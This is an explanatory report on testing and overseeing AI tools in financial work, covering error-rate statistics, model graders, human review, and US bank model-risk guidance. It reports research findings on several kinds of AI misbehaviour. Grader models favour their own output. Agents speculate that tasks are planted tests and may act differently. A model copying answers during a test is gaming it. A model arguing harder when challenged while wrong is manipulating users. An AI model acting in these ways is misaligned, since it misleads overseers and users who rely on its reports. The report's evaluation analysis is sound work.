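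Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. The early bugs showed up almost at once, but each later one took longer to find. If that trend continued, the last bug engineers had to remove for the program to meet its reliability target would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that anyone can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

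Testing is more practical for payments than for flight control because an AI tool can work through years of old transfers in a short time. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can work for a system like this, which receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. But they point out that somebody must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. If a transfer went to the wrong account years ago and nobody complained, the records will show that account as the right answer, and a tool that repeats the mistake will pass the test.

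A firm with a very low tolerance therefore has to get most of its protection from something other than the tool's measured accuracy.

An automatic check can reduce the number of test cases needed, because the firm can test the tool and the check separately. If the tool prepares 600 transfers without an error, its error rate is probably below 0.5%. If a program that compares each transfer with the approved recipient and amount then stops all of 300 planted errors, it probably misses fewer than 1% of errors. Multiplying these limits suggests that fewer than 0.005% of transfers would be wrong and get past the check, a result that takes 900 cases instead of 60,000. Confidence in this combined limit is about 90%, somewhat lower than for each limit alone, because either could be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors resemble the tool's own.

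The tool and the check on it may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Something that causes the tool to make an error, such as a forged supplier record, may also cause the check to miss it.

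Limiting the payment amount reduces the loss from each error, but not the error rate. If the tool may release only payments of up to $1,000 on its own, a $2 check that catches 80% of errors is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 0.25%. About 1,200 test cases without an error can support the claim that the tool's rate is below that. Making payments reversible also reduces the loss. If the firm holds each $50,000 transfer until the next day, and can cancel or recover enough of the wrong ones to bring the average loss down to $500, the same check is worth its cost only above an error rate of 0.5%, and 600 cases without an error are enough.

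### When a model marks the work

A short program can mark a test when every case has one right answer, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. Marking summaries and answers to customers requires judgement, and because expert time is expensive, many testers use a language model instead. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), experts needed more than two and a half hours per task to mark financial models. A language model is faster, but it makes mistakes that affect the measured error rate.

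The grader for MBABench-2.0, a spreadsheet benchmark, is one of the better documented graders. Poeltl and colleagues first tested it on workbooks in which they had planted a violation of one of its 109 criteria, and on correct versions of the same workbooks. They then had experts mark 12 workbooks that agents had produced.

| Test of the grader | Verdicts | Correct | False alarms | Violations missed |
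|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted violations and correct versions | 654 | 98.2% | 0.31% | 3.4% |
| Agents' own workbooks, marked by experts | 1,152 | 96.4% | 1.82% | 11.1% |

The grader missed violations about three times as often in real work as in the planted examples, so a firm that tests its payment checks with planted errors may also overestimate how many real errors they catch. Most of the criteria were satisfied, and a grader that approved everything would have scored about 80%, which makes the 96.4% less reassuring than it looks. Poeltl and colleagues allow for false alarms by letting a workbook pass with a few violations, and they describe the resulting pass rates as upper limits.

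A firm can correct a measured error rate for its grader's mistakes. Let f be the share of work the grader flags, s the share of real errors it catches, and a the share of correct work it flags by mistake. The true error rate is (f − a)/(s − a). Suppose a grader with the MBABench-2.0 rates flags 36 of 1,000 answers to customers. The formula gives (0.036 − 0.0182)/(0.889 − 0.0182), or 2.0%, so about half of the flags are false alarms. If a person reviews the 36 and confirms 18 errors, the firm can divide 18 by 0.889 to estimate about 20 errors in all, which is again 2.0%.

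The person is necessary at low error rates because this grader would flag 1.8% of the answers from a flawless tool, nearly three times the 0.625% threshold. Missed errors also make a clean result less convincing. If a grader misses 11.1% of errors, it takes about 540 cases without a detected error, instead of 480, to support an error rate below 0.625%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this correction in terms of accuracy, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the grader. In one of their examples, the grader approves 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A tool that is right half the time would appear 60% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear 84% accurate. When such a grader approves 30% of the answers, a firm needs about 200 human-marked cases to narrow the 95% interval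 for the true accuracy to ten percentage points.

The correction can also make matters worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that it becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It can also fail when a tester measures the grader's accuracy on one model's answers and applies the result to another's. In a test on biology questions, this produced a confident finding that the worse of two models was better. A firm that compares two tools should therefore have people mark a sample of each tool's answers.

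According to Payzun and colleagues, graders often favour long answers, polite answers and answers with confident references, even invented ones. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that most models were also too generous to their own work, even where the criterion was whether a program passed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failures as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because the grader and the model share some wrong beliefs. But Poeltl and colleagues found no sign of self-preference when they had a Claude model regrade workbooks that a GPT model had marked. Because these findings differ, a firm has to measure self-preference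 in its own grader.

In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, detailed marking instructions raised the correlation between a model's marks and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but the model still gave AI-made work higher marks than the experts did.

Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that graders from different companies were about as likely to share errors as graders from the same company. In up to 28% of its comparisons, a test that treated each grader's vote as independent evidence found one system significantly better, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. In Bank-World, two graders agreed on more than 96% of the criteria but disagreed on which model had the best average score in the tasks with a manager. Rupawalla notes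 that agreement between graders doesn't show that a grade is correct.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, offers a way to check a grader without reviewing every answer. Two models marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then marked those 252, plus another 252 on which the models had agreed, without seeing either model's verdict. The main grader matched the researcher on about 91% of answers after weighting. Judging by the published figures, the researcher disagreed with both models on roughly 6% of the answers on which the models agreed. These answers accounted for more than half of the main grader's mistakes, so a firm that reviewed only the disagreements would have missed most of them.

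### How a test can mislead

The answers to a public test may already be in a tool's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 well-known programming tasks and on slightly altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, but falls of this size suggest that the models had partly learned the originals. A firm's own invoices are unlikely to be in any training data, which is one of the best reasons to test a tool on them.

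*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that keeping test cases private doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an agent may also find the answers while it works. This can easily happen by accident in a bookkeeping test. If the agent can search a ledger that already contains last year's payments, it can copy the clerk's entry instead of reading the invoice. The firm therefore has to restore the records to their state on the day each invoice arrived.

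A supplier's demonstration doesn't measure a tool's error rate if the supplier chose the files. Fifty invoices processed without an error would put the upper limit on that rate at about 6%, but only if the supplier had drawn them at random. A buyer can bring its own files to the demonstration, including a few that its staff found difficult.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results either way. The model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. While developing Bank-World, Rupawalla saw an agent describe an email as "likely planted" and wonder whether the task was a trap. Rupawalla removed the most obvious clues, but agents continued to speculate about the evaluator in both successful and failed attempts. Real records, with their ordinary clutter,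 contain fewer signs of a test than invented companies do, and new work contains the fewest.

Finally, a tool may change within a month of passing the test. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, though the version name stayed the same. The fall doesn't prove that the model had become less capable, because a change in formatting alone can stop a program from running. But a firm that fed the output directly into other software would have had the same trouble whatever the cause. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model a firm names in its compliance documents may differ from the one its supplier is running.

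The firm can also change a tool's behaviour itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists revised instructions and updated document collections among the things that can do this without any change to the surrounding program. The test report should therefore record the model version, settings, instructions and documents. Payzun and colleagues recommend retesting when any of these changes, using cases the tool previously got right, its known failures and the high-risk cases. The retest can be much smaller than the original test because its purpose is to detect a change.

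### Running the tool beside existing staff

In a side-by-side trial, clerks process new invoices as usual while the tool prepares the same payments but cannot release them. This gives the firm a large sample of current work at little risk, and running the tool on a month's 10,000 invoices costs only $1,000.

If the tool gets 2% of 10,000 invoices wrong and the clerks get 0.5% wrong, and they rarely make mistakes on the same ones, their results will differ on about 250. Someone who doesn't know which result came from the tool should decide which is correct. The trial then also measures the clerks' error rate and shows which of the tool's errors the existing controls would have stopped.

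The other 9,750 or so invoices need checking too, since the tool and the clerk may both have relied on the same wrong purchase order. If a random sample of 300 contains no errors, up to 1% of the rest, or almost 100 invoices, could still be wrong. An error-free sample of 3,000 would reduce that to about ten. Some errors will emerge only when suppliers complain, so the firm should wait a payment cycle or two before adding up the results.

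Agents are harder to test this way because their later steps depend on their earlier ones. An agent that can't post an entry may stop, or try something it wouldn't do in normal use. The firm can instead let the agent make changes in a copy of the accounting system, and refresh that copy from the real records every night.

Even a good offline trial doesn't show how people will respond once the tool's work takes effect. A customer may ignore a correct answer, or ring again because it was confusing. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a team can rely on offline tests alone only if, across a series of similar changes, improvements in those tests have reliably predicted improvements in use. In data on 183 past changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, the connection was so weak that all of them would have needed a live trial under Schultzberg's rule. Upworthy's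 material has little in common with accounting, where the number of correct payments measures success much more directly than most offline scores do. The warning applies mainly to chatbots and other tools whose value depends on what customers do next.

A live trial can begin by giving the tool a small, randomly chosen share of cases and a low limit on payments, while staff handle the rest. Random assignment lets the firm fairly compare complaints, corrections and repeat calls between the two groups. Schultzberg also advises continuing to run live trials on a few randomly chosen changes that pass the offline test. Without these trials, a team could not tell whether its offline test had stopped predicting what happens in use.

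## How well people catch the tool's errors

Most firms that doubt a tool's accuracy have a person check its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed relied mainly on human evaluation. How much this protects a firm depends on the share of errors the person catches (the catch rate), which few firms have measured. In the invoice example, a tool with a 2% error rate gets 200 of the month's 10,000 invoices wrong.

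| Way of working | Wrong payments a month | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Checker who catches 80% of errors | 40 | $3.70 |
| Checker who catches 60% | 80 | $5.30 |
| Checker who catches 40% | 120 | $6.90 |
| Checker who catches 20% | 160 | $8.50 |
| No check | 200 | $8.10 |
| By hand | 50 | $8.00 |

If people catch fewer than 75% of the tool's errors, the firm makes more wrong payments than its clerks would by hand, although it still saves money. If they catch fewer than 25%, the check costs more than it saves.

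### Why checking gets worse as the tool improves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns the worker into a supervisor, who then loses the practice needed to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, which they called complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010, and attributed both complacency and the uncritical acceptance of automated advice to how people divide their attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting mistakes, following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag. For example, someone checking invoices might approve a wrong amount on the tool's advice, or overlook a duplicate because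 the tool didn't flag it.

As a tool improves, its errors become rarer, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Someone who checks 200 invoices a day encounters about four errors a day if the tool's error rate is 2%, but only about two a week if it is 0.2%. Approval soon becomes a habit. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

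Checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A checker who knows the tool's error rate and weighs time against the cost of a missed error will spend less time checking as errors get rarer. As long as any checking is worthwhile, the share of items that go out with an error stays at κ/(c − R), where c is the cost of a missed error and R is the cost of repairing one the checker finds.

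If $2 of checking catches 80% of invoice errors, κ is about $1.24 of the checker's time. If we ignore the cost of repairs, the model gives these results.

| Tool's error rate | Best amount to spend on each check | Catch rate | Errors left per 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.31 | 84% | 31 |
| 1% | $1.45 | 69% | 31 |
| 0.5% | $0.59 | 38% | 31 |
| 0.2% | Nothing | 0% | 20 |

A brief check is still worth its cost at 0.5%, below the earlier threshold of 0.625%, because it costs less than the $2 per check assumed for that threshold. In this model, a better tool saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of wrong payments until it is good enough to need no checking.

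Checkers rarely know the tool's error rate, and trusting the tool too much costs more than trusting it too little. If the true rate is 2%, a checker who thinks it is ten times lower would not check at all, and the firm would lose about $4.40 per invoice compared with the best choice. A checker who thinks it is ten times higher would waste about $1.70 per invoice. Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer that compared briefs with company filings. When the reviewer was given the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may respond less mechanically than the AI reviewer did.

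Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that reviewers get bored and miss mistakes because the model is usually right. Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, adds that AI can reinforce bad decisions. Martin (2026), in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*, reports that research by MIT and Commonwealth Bank of Australia recommends "beneficial friction", meaning steps that deliberately slow staff down.

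### Experiments with known errors

In the most detailed recent experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

Other experiments measured how often people overrule a wrong chatbot. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* gives the results for 359 of them, and PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment with pay and instant feedback. For comparison, *AI Agent Swarms as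 Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientists reviewed manuscripts with planted errors or weaknesses.

| People | Errors they should have caught | Share caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 programmers | Hidden faults in an agent's code | 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| 359 people with a chatbot | Wrong answers to reasoning questions | 20% | Futurism |
| People with a chatbot, pay and instant feedback | The same kind of wrong answers | 42% | PsyPost |
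| Scientific reviewers, without AI | Errors planted in manuscripts | 25% to 33% | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* |

A good clerk checking invoices may do better than these people, because the right answer is on the page. But a third of the programmers' tasks contained hidden faults, compared with 2% in the invoice example, and rarer errors are harder to catch. The 80% catch rate in that example is therefore best treated as optimistic until the firm has measured its own.

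Programmers with more expertise caught more of the hidden faults. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so their training may not be the reason.

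A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, but if the pattern holds, a warning email after a bad payment will do little to make people check the following week's invoices more carefully. Reminding people that they are responsible may not help either. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, telling users that the final decision was theirs didn't reduce over-reliance on the tool, but showing them separate ratings instead of a single score did.

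Time pressure has had mixed effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They did so equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled them.

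Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did work that resembled their own. This is a good reason to give less weight to the chatbot quizzes, although a clerk with 200 invoices to process also has an incentive to hurry.

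### Evidence from lending and consulting

Field data from lending show that human review can help or hurt. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender to small businesses whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The model predicts credit risk and is not a chatbot. The officers' changes raised profit on 52% of the loans but lowered average profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did best when they used information that the model lacked, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They did worse on complicated applications, at busy times, just before dinner, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets.

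The lender had brought people back partly because the model was rejecting too many applicants, and the model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans these officers approved. Frequent disagreement with the model therefore does not prove good judgement. In another lending study, human evaluators did improve on a highly accurate algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the gain to a fairly small set of cases in which the evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

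*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used a language model. When they challenged its analysis, the model argued harder, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", according to MIT Sloan. A checker should therefore compare the tool's answer with the invoice or contract, because asking the tool whether it is sure may only produce a more convincing version of the mistake.

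Auditors' behaviour is less well documented. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have designed two experiments to test whether automating audit work lowers auditors' motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgement.

### Ways to improve the check

**Showing the source beside each figure.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer errors when correcting them took effort. Explanations can make people trust a tool too much, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce this overtrust when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error roughly halves the number that get through, but making the tool more accurate does not have this effect. An audit tool described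 in the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* shows sources by linking each legal disclosure requirement to the relevant passage of a company's report. The researchers surveyed auditors about the tool, so their study doesn't show how many more errors auditors catch with it.

A source reference can be wrong. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model reviewed a table in which researchers had swapped rows and columns. It approved all 40 of the wrong entries and gave page numbers for them. People also tend to take citations as a sign of accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The invoice tool should therefore show an image of the part of the invoice that contains the amount, so that the clerk can quickly compare it with the amount the tool recorded.

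The FCA tested whether consumers could spot errors in credit decisions. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a list of the data that the algorithm had used helped people challenge faulty logic but made wrong data harder to notice.

For a few critical fields, the checker can enter the value before seeing the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that forced verification takes up scarce time and can strengthen someone's attachment to a mistaken first view. Such attachment is less of a risk when entering a bank account number than when judging how to value an asset.

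**Checking a random sample** of invoices measures errors but stops few of them. If a clerk checks a tenth of the invoices and catches 80% of the errors there, the clerk stops only 16 of the 200 wrong payments. Sampling is more useful for rechecking invoices that a first checker has approved. Rechecking 500 of these a month costs $1,000 and would reveal about two errors if the first checker catches 80%, or six if the first checker catches 40%. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so the firm would need several months of rechecks to tell the two rates apart.

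**A business can send only doubtful or large items to a person.** In the earlier confidence-score example, the 3,000 invoices with confidence below 99% contained 186 of the 200 errors. About one in 16 of those invoices has an error, compared with one in 50 overall, which should make it easier for a person checking only those to stay alert. At the same 80% catch rate, about 51 wrong payments would get through instead of 40, but the monthly cost would fall from $37,000 to about $27,500. Large payments should go to a person whatever the tool's confidence.

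How much this saves depends on the tool's confidence scores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Choosing what to review by confidence score misses the mistakes a tool makes confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined such mistakes in three small models that answered questions about company reports. It found that 38% to 53% were miscalculations and 27% to 38% came from picking the wrong figure. A detector that read the models' internal states found many of the miscalculations, but a firm that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those states.

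*Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends giving reviewers an explanation with each confidence score and letting the tool learn from their corrections. But if the tool learns too quickly, it may treat an unusual invoice as typical.

Checking work with several AI models can catch more errors than using one, but shared errors limit the gain. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

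Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which can be a serious problem in financial work. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial statements, and seven of its 14 runs reported an error in every statement, including the correct ones. Different instructions might have changed this result. A conventional rule-based program raised no false alarms but missed errors it had no rule for. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that long accounts of how someone had done the work also led some models to reject correct work.

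Suppose a second model catches 70% of the invoice tool's errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct invoices. It would flag 140 wrong invoices and 490 correct ones, so 78% of its flags would be false alarms, and a person reviewing them might start to dismiss them. If that person still recognised 80% of the flagged errors, 88 wrong payments would get through, more than twice as many as if the person had checked every invoice. The second model works better as an addition to ordinary checking. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the US food-assistance programme. If AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by also reviewing some unflagged cases.

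The firm can plant 50 invoices with known errors in the month's queue and count how many the checker finds. This costs about $100 in checking time, and 50 invoices are enough to easily distinguish a checker who finds 40 errors from one who finds 20. The payment software must hold a list of the planted invoices and block them even if the checker approves them. The errors should copy real ones from the tool's test, such as a valid account number that belongs to the wrong supplier, because obvious errors would make the catch rate look too high.

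Telling checkers how they did may also improve the catch rate. The programmers caught 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. In the chatbot experiment, pay and instant feedback together raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20% to 42%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a test with a model that was usually wrong. People got 27% of answers right without the AI and 9% with it, and paying them raised the 9% only to 16%.

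### How to tell whether approval is real

A signature or a click on "approve" doesn't show that anyone checked the work. Hsu and colleagues argue that a firm can't claim that people approve an agent's actions if the logs show that they accept them reflexively. The figures below assume a 2% error rate and a checker who costs $40 an hour, so a three-minute check costs $2.

| What the firm records | If the checker catches 80% | Sign of habitual approval |
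|---|---|---|
| Time per invoice | About three minutes, longer for complicated invoices | A few seconds, whatever the invoice |
| Corrections and rejections | About 160 justified ones a month | 80 or fewer, with no evidence that the tool has improved |
| Opening the original invoice | Nearly every time | Rarely |
| Planted errors found | About 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 or fewer |

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. If corrections fall from 160 to 80 a month, the checker may have become careless, or the tool's error rate may have halved. The firm can tell which happened by planting errors, because it knows how many there are to catch.

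Approval times are useful too. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. A minimum time per invoice would be easy to impose, but reviewers could meet it by leaving the screen open.

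Asking the checkers how sure they are is much less useful. The programmers rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person.

### What checking costs

Checking an AI tool's output can take as long as doing the work, in which case the tool saves no time. This happened in a METR experiment that Lijo reanalysed, where experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts, but GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast once an expert had reviewed every output and redone the failures. Even if every output had been perfect, the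 time spent on review would have limited the gain to 3.6 times. These models are now old, and better ones need fewer repairs, but somebody still has to review their output.

Low-quality AI output also takes up the time of whoever receives it. American Banker's *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI-generated 'workslop'* cites a survey in which employees estimated that they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each piece. The lost time cost $186 a month for each affected worker, though people's estimates of their own lost time are rough.

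Long tasks leave more time for checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents took under an hour to build financial models that took experts 18.3 hours on average, so a usable model would still save a lot of time even after several hours of review. But many weren't usable, and repairing a flawed one could be less efficient than starting again.

Clerks paid $40 an hour need 1,500 hours a month to process 10,000 invoices by hand, while a checker paid the same rate needs 500 hours to review the tool's work. After paying for the tool, the firm saves $39,000 a month. If the checker catches 80% of the tool's errors, the firm also makes ten fewer wrong payments than before, which raises the saving to $43,000. If the checker catches only 40%, it makes 70 more, which cost $28,000 at $400 each and reduce the saving to $11,000. Lijo suggests calculating the cost per error at which such a saving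 disappears. At the 40% catch rate, it is $39,000 divided by 70, or about $557, and the firm would be better off with its clerks if a wrong payment cost more than that.

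## Documenting the case for use and keeping it valid

After testing the tool and the people who check it, a firm has to convince others who weren't involved in the tests that the tool is reliable enough to use. Assurance is the evidence and independent checking that justify relying on a deployment, and each audience wants a different part of it.

| Who asks | Main concern | Useful evidence for the invoice tool |
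|---|---|---|
| Board | What errors could cost, and who is responsible | Expected and worst plausible losses; the name of one owner |
| Auditor | Whether the tool could misstate the accounts | Test results for every version in use during the year; records of checks |
| Supervisor of a bank or insurer | Whether anyone independent has challenged the tool | Inventory entry, validation report, incident log |
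| Customer or supplier | Whether mistakes will affect them, and who corrects them | Error rate on similar work; a way to complain |

An audit covers a whole year, so a test from March is weak evidence about a tool whose supplier replaced the model in June.

### What banks do with older models

Banks have the most practice at making this kind of case. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on managing model risk. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, banks had relied before the 2008 financial crisis on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crash, and too few people had challenged those models.

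Under this approach, a bank keeps an inventory of its models that records each one's purpose and owner. People who did not build the model validate it by checking whether its method suits its purpose and comparing its predictions with what happened. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it is in use. Suppose a credit model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) will default within a year, and 90 do. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 75 defaults, so either the model or the economy has changed, and the bank has to decide whether it can keep using the model.

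Most of this works for a language model too. The invoice firm can list its tool in an inventory, have someone outside the project test it, and compare its payments with the correct ones. Examining the method is harder, because a firm that rents a model can't see how the developer trained it, and no accepted theory explains why it reads one invoice correctly and misreads the next. The firm therefore has to rely more on measured results than it would for a credit score.

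Even compiling the inventory can be difficult. The American Banker piece asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes without making a phone call. It also points out that staff may use AI through browser extensions and personal accounts, which a list of approved tools would miss.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two.

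| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
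| Comparison with outcomes | Detailed procedures, including early-warning measures | The same principle, stated briefly |
| Generative AI and agents | No exclusion | Out of scope |

As a result, a bank's model inventory could omit both an AI agent and the simple spreadsheet the agent builds, even though spreadsheets have a poor record.

The new guidance is also not enforceable. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but Orrick notes that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks also have some reason not to take the word "guidance" literally, because GAO, the congressional audit office, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, according to the American Banker piece.

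In April the regulators also said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. This request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and they do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has filled part of the gap with a framework that helps its examiners assess how banks use AI, announced on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, following the wording of a recent executive order. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the tool and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following program that can start payments may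 be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework does show them what examiners may ask. Before deploying an agent, and again after any material change, a bank might document what the agent is and isn't for, who can start it, what data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review or suspend it.

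*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have also asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

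### Whether the exclusion was right

Supporters of the exclusion say the old guidance did not fit. In May 1, 2026 remarks published by the Federal Reserve, Governor Michelle Bowman argued that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose and that AI may need a different approach. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had complained that the 2011 guidance discouraged banks from using AI even for fraud detection and cybersecurity, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets the exclusion as a response to technology that changes too fast for a fixed framework, not as a sign that banks can stop managing the risk.

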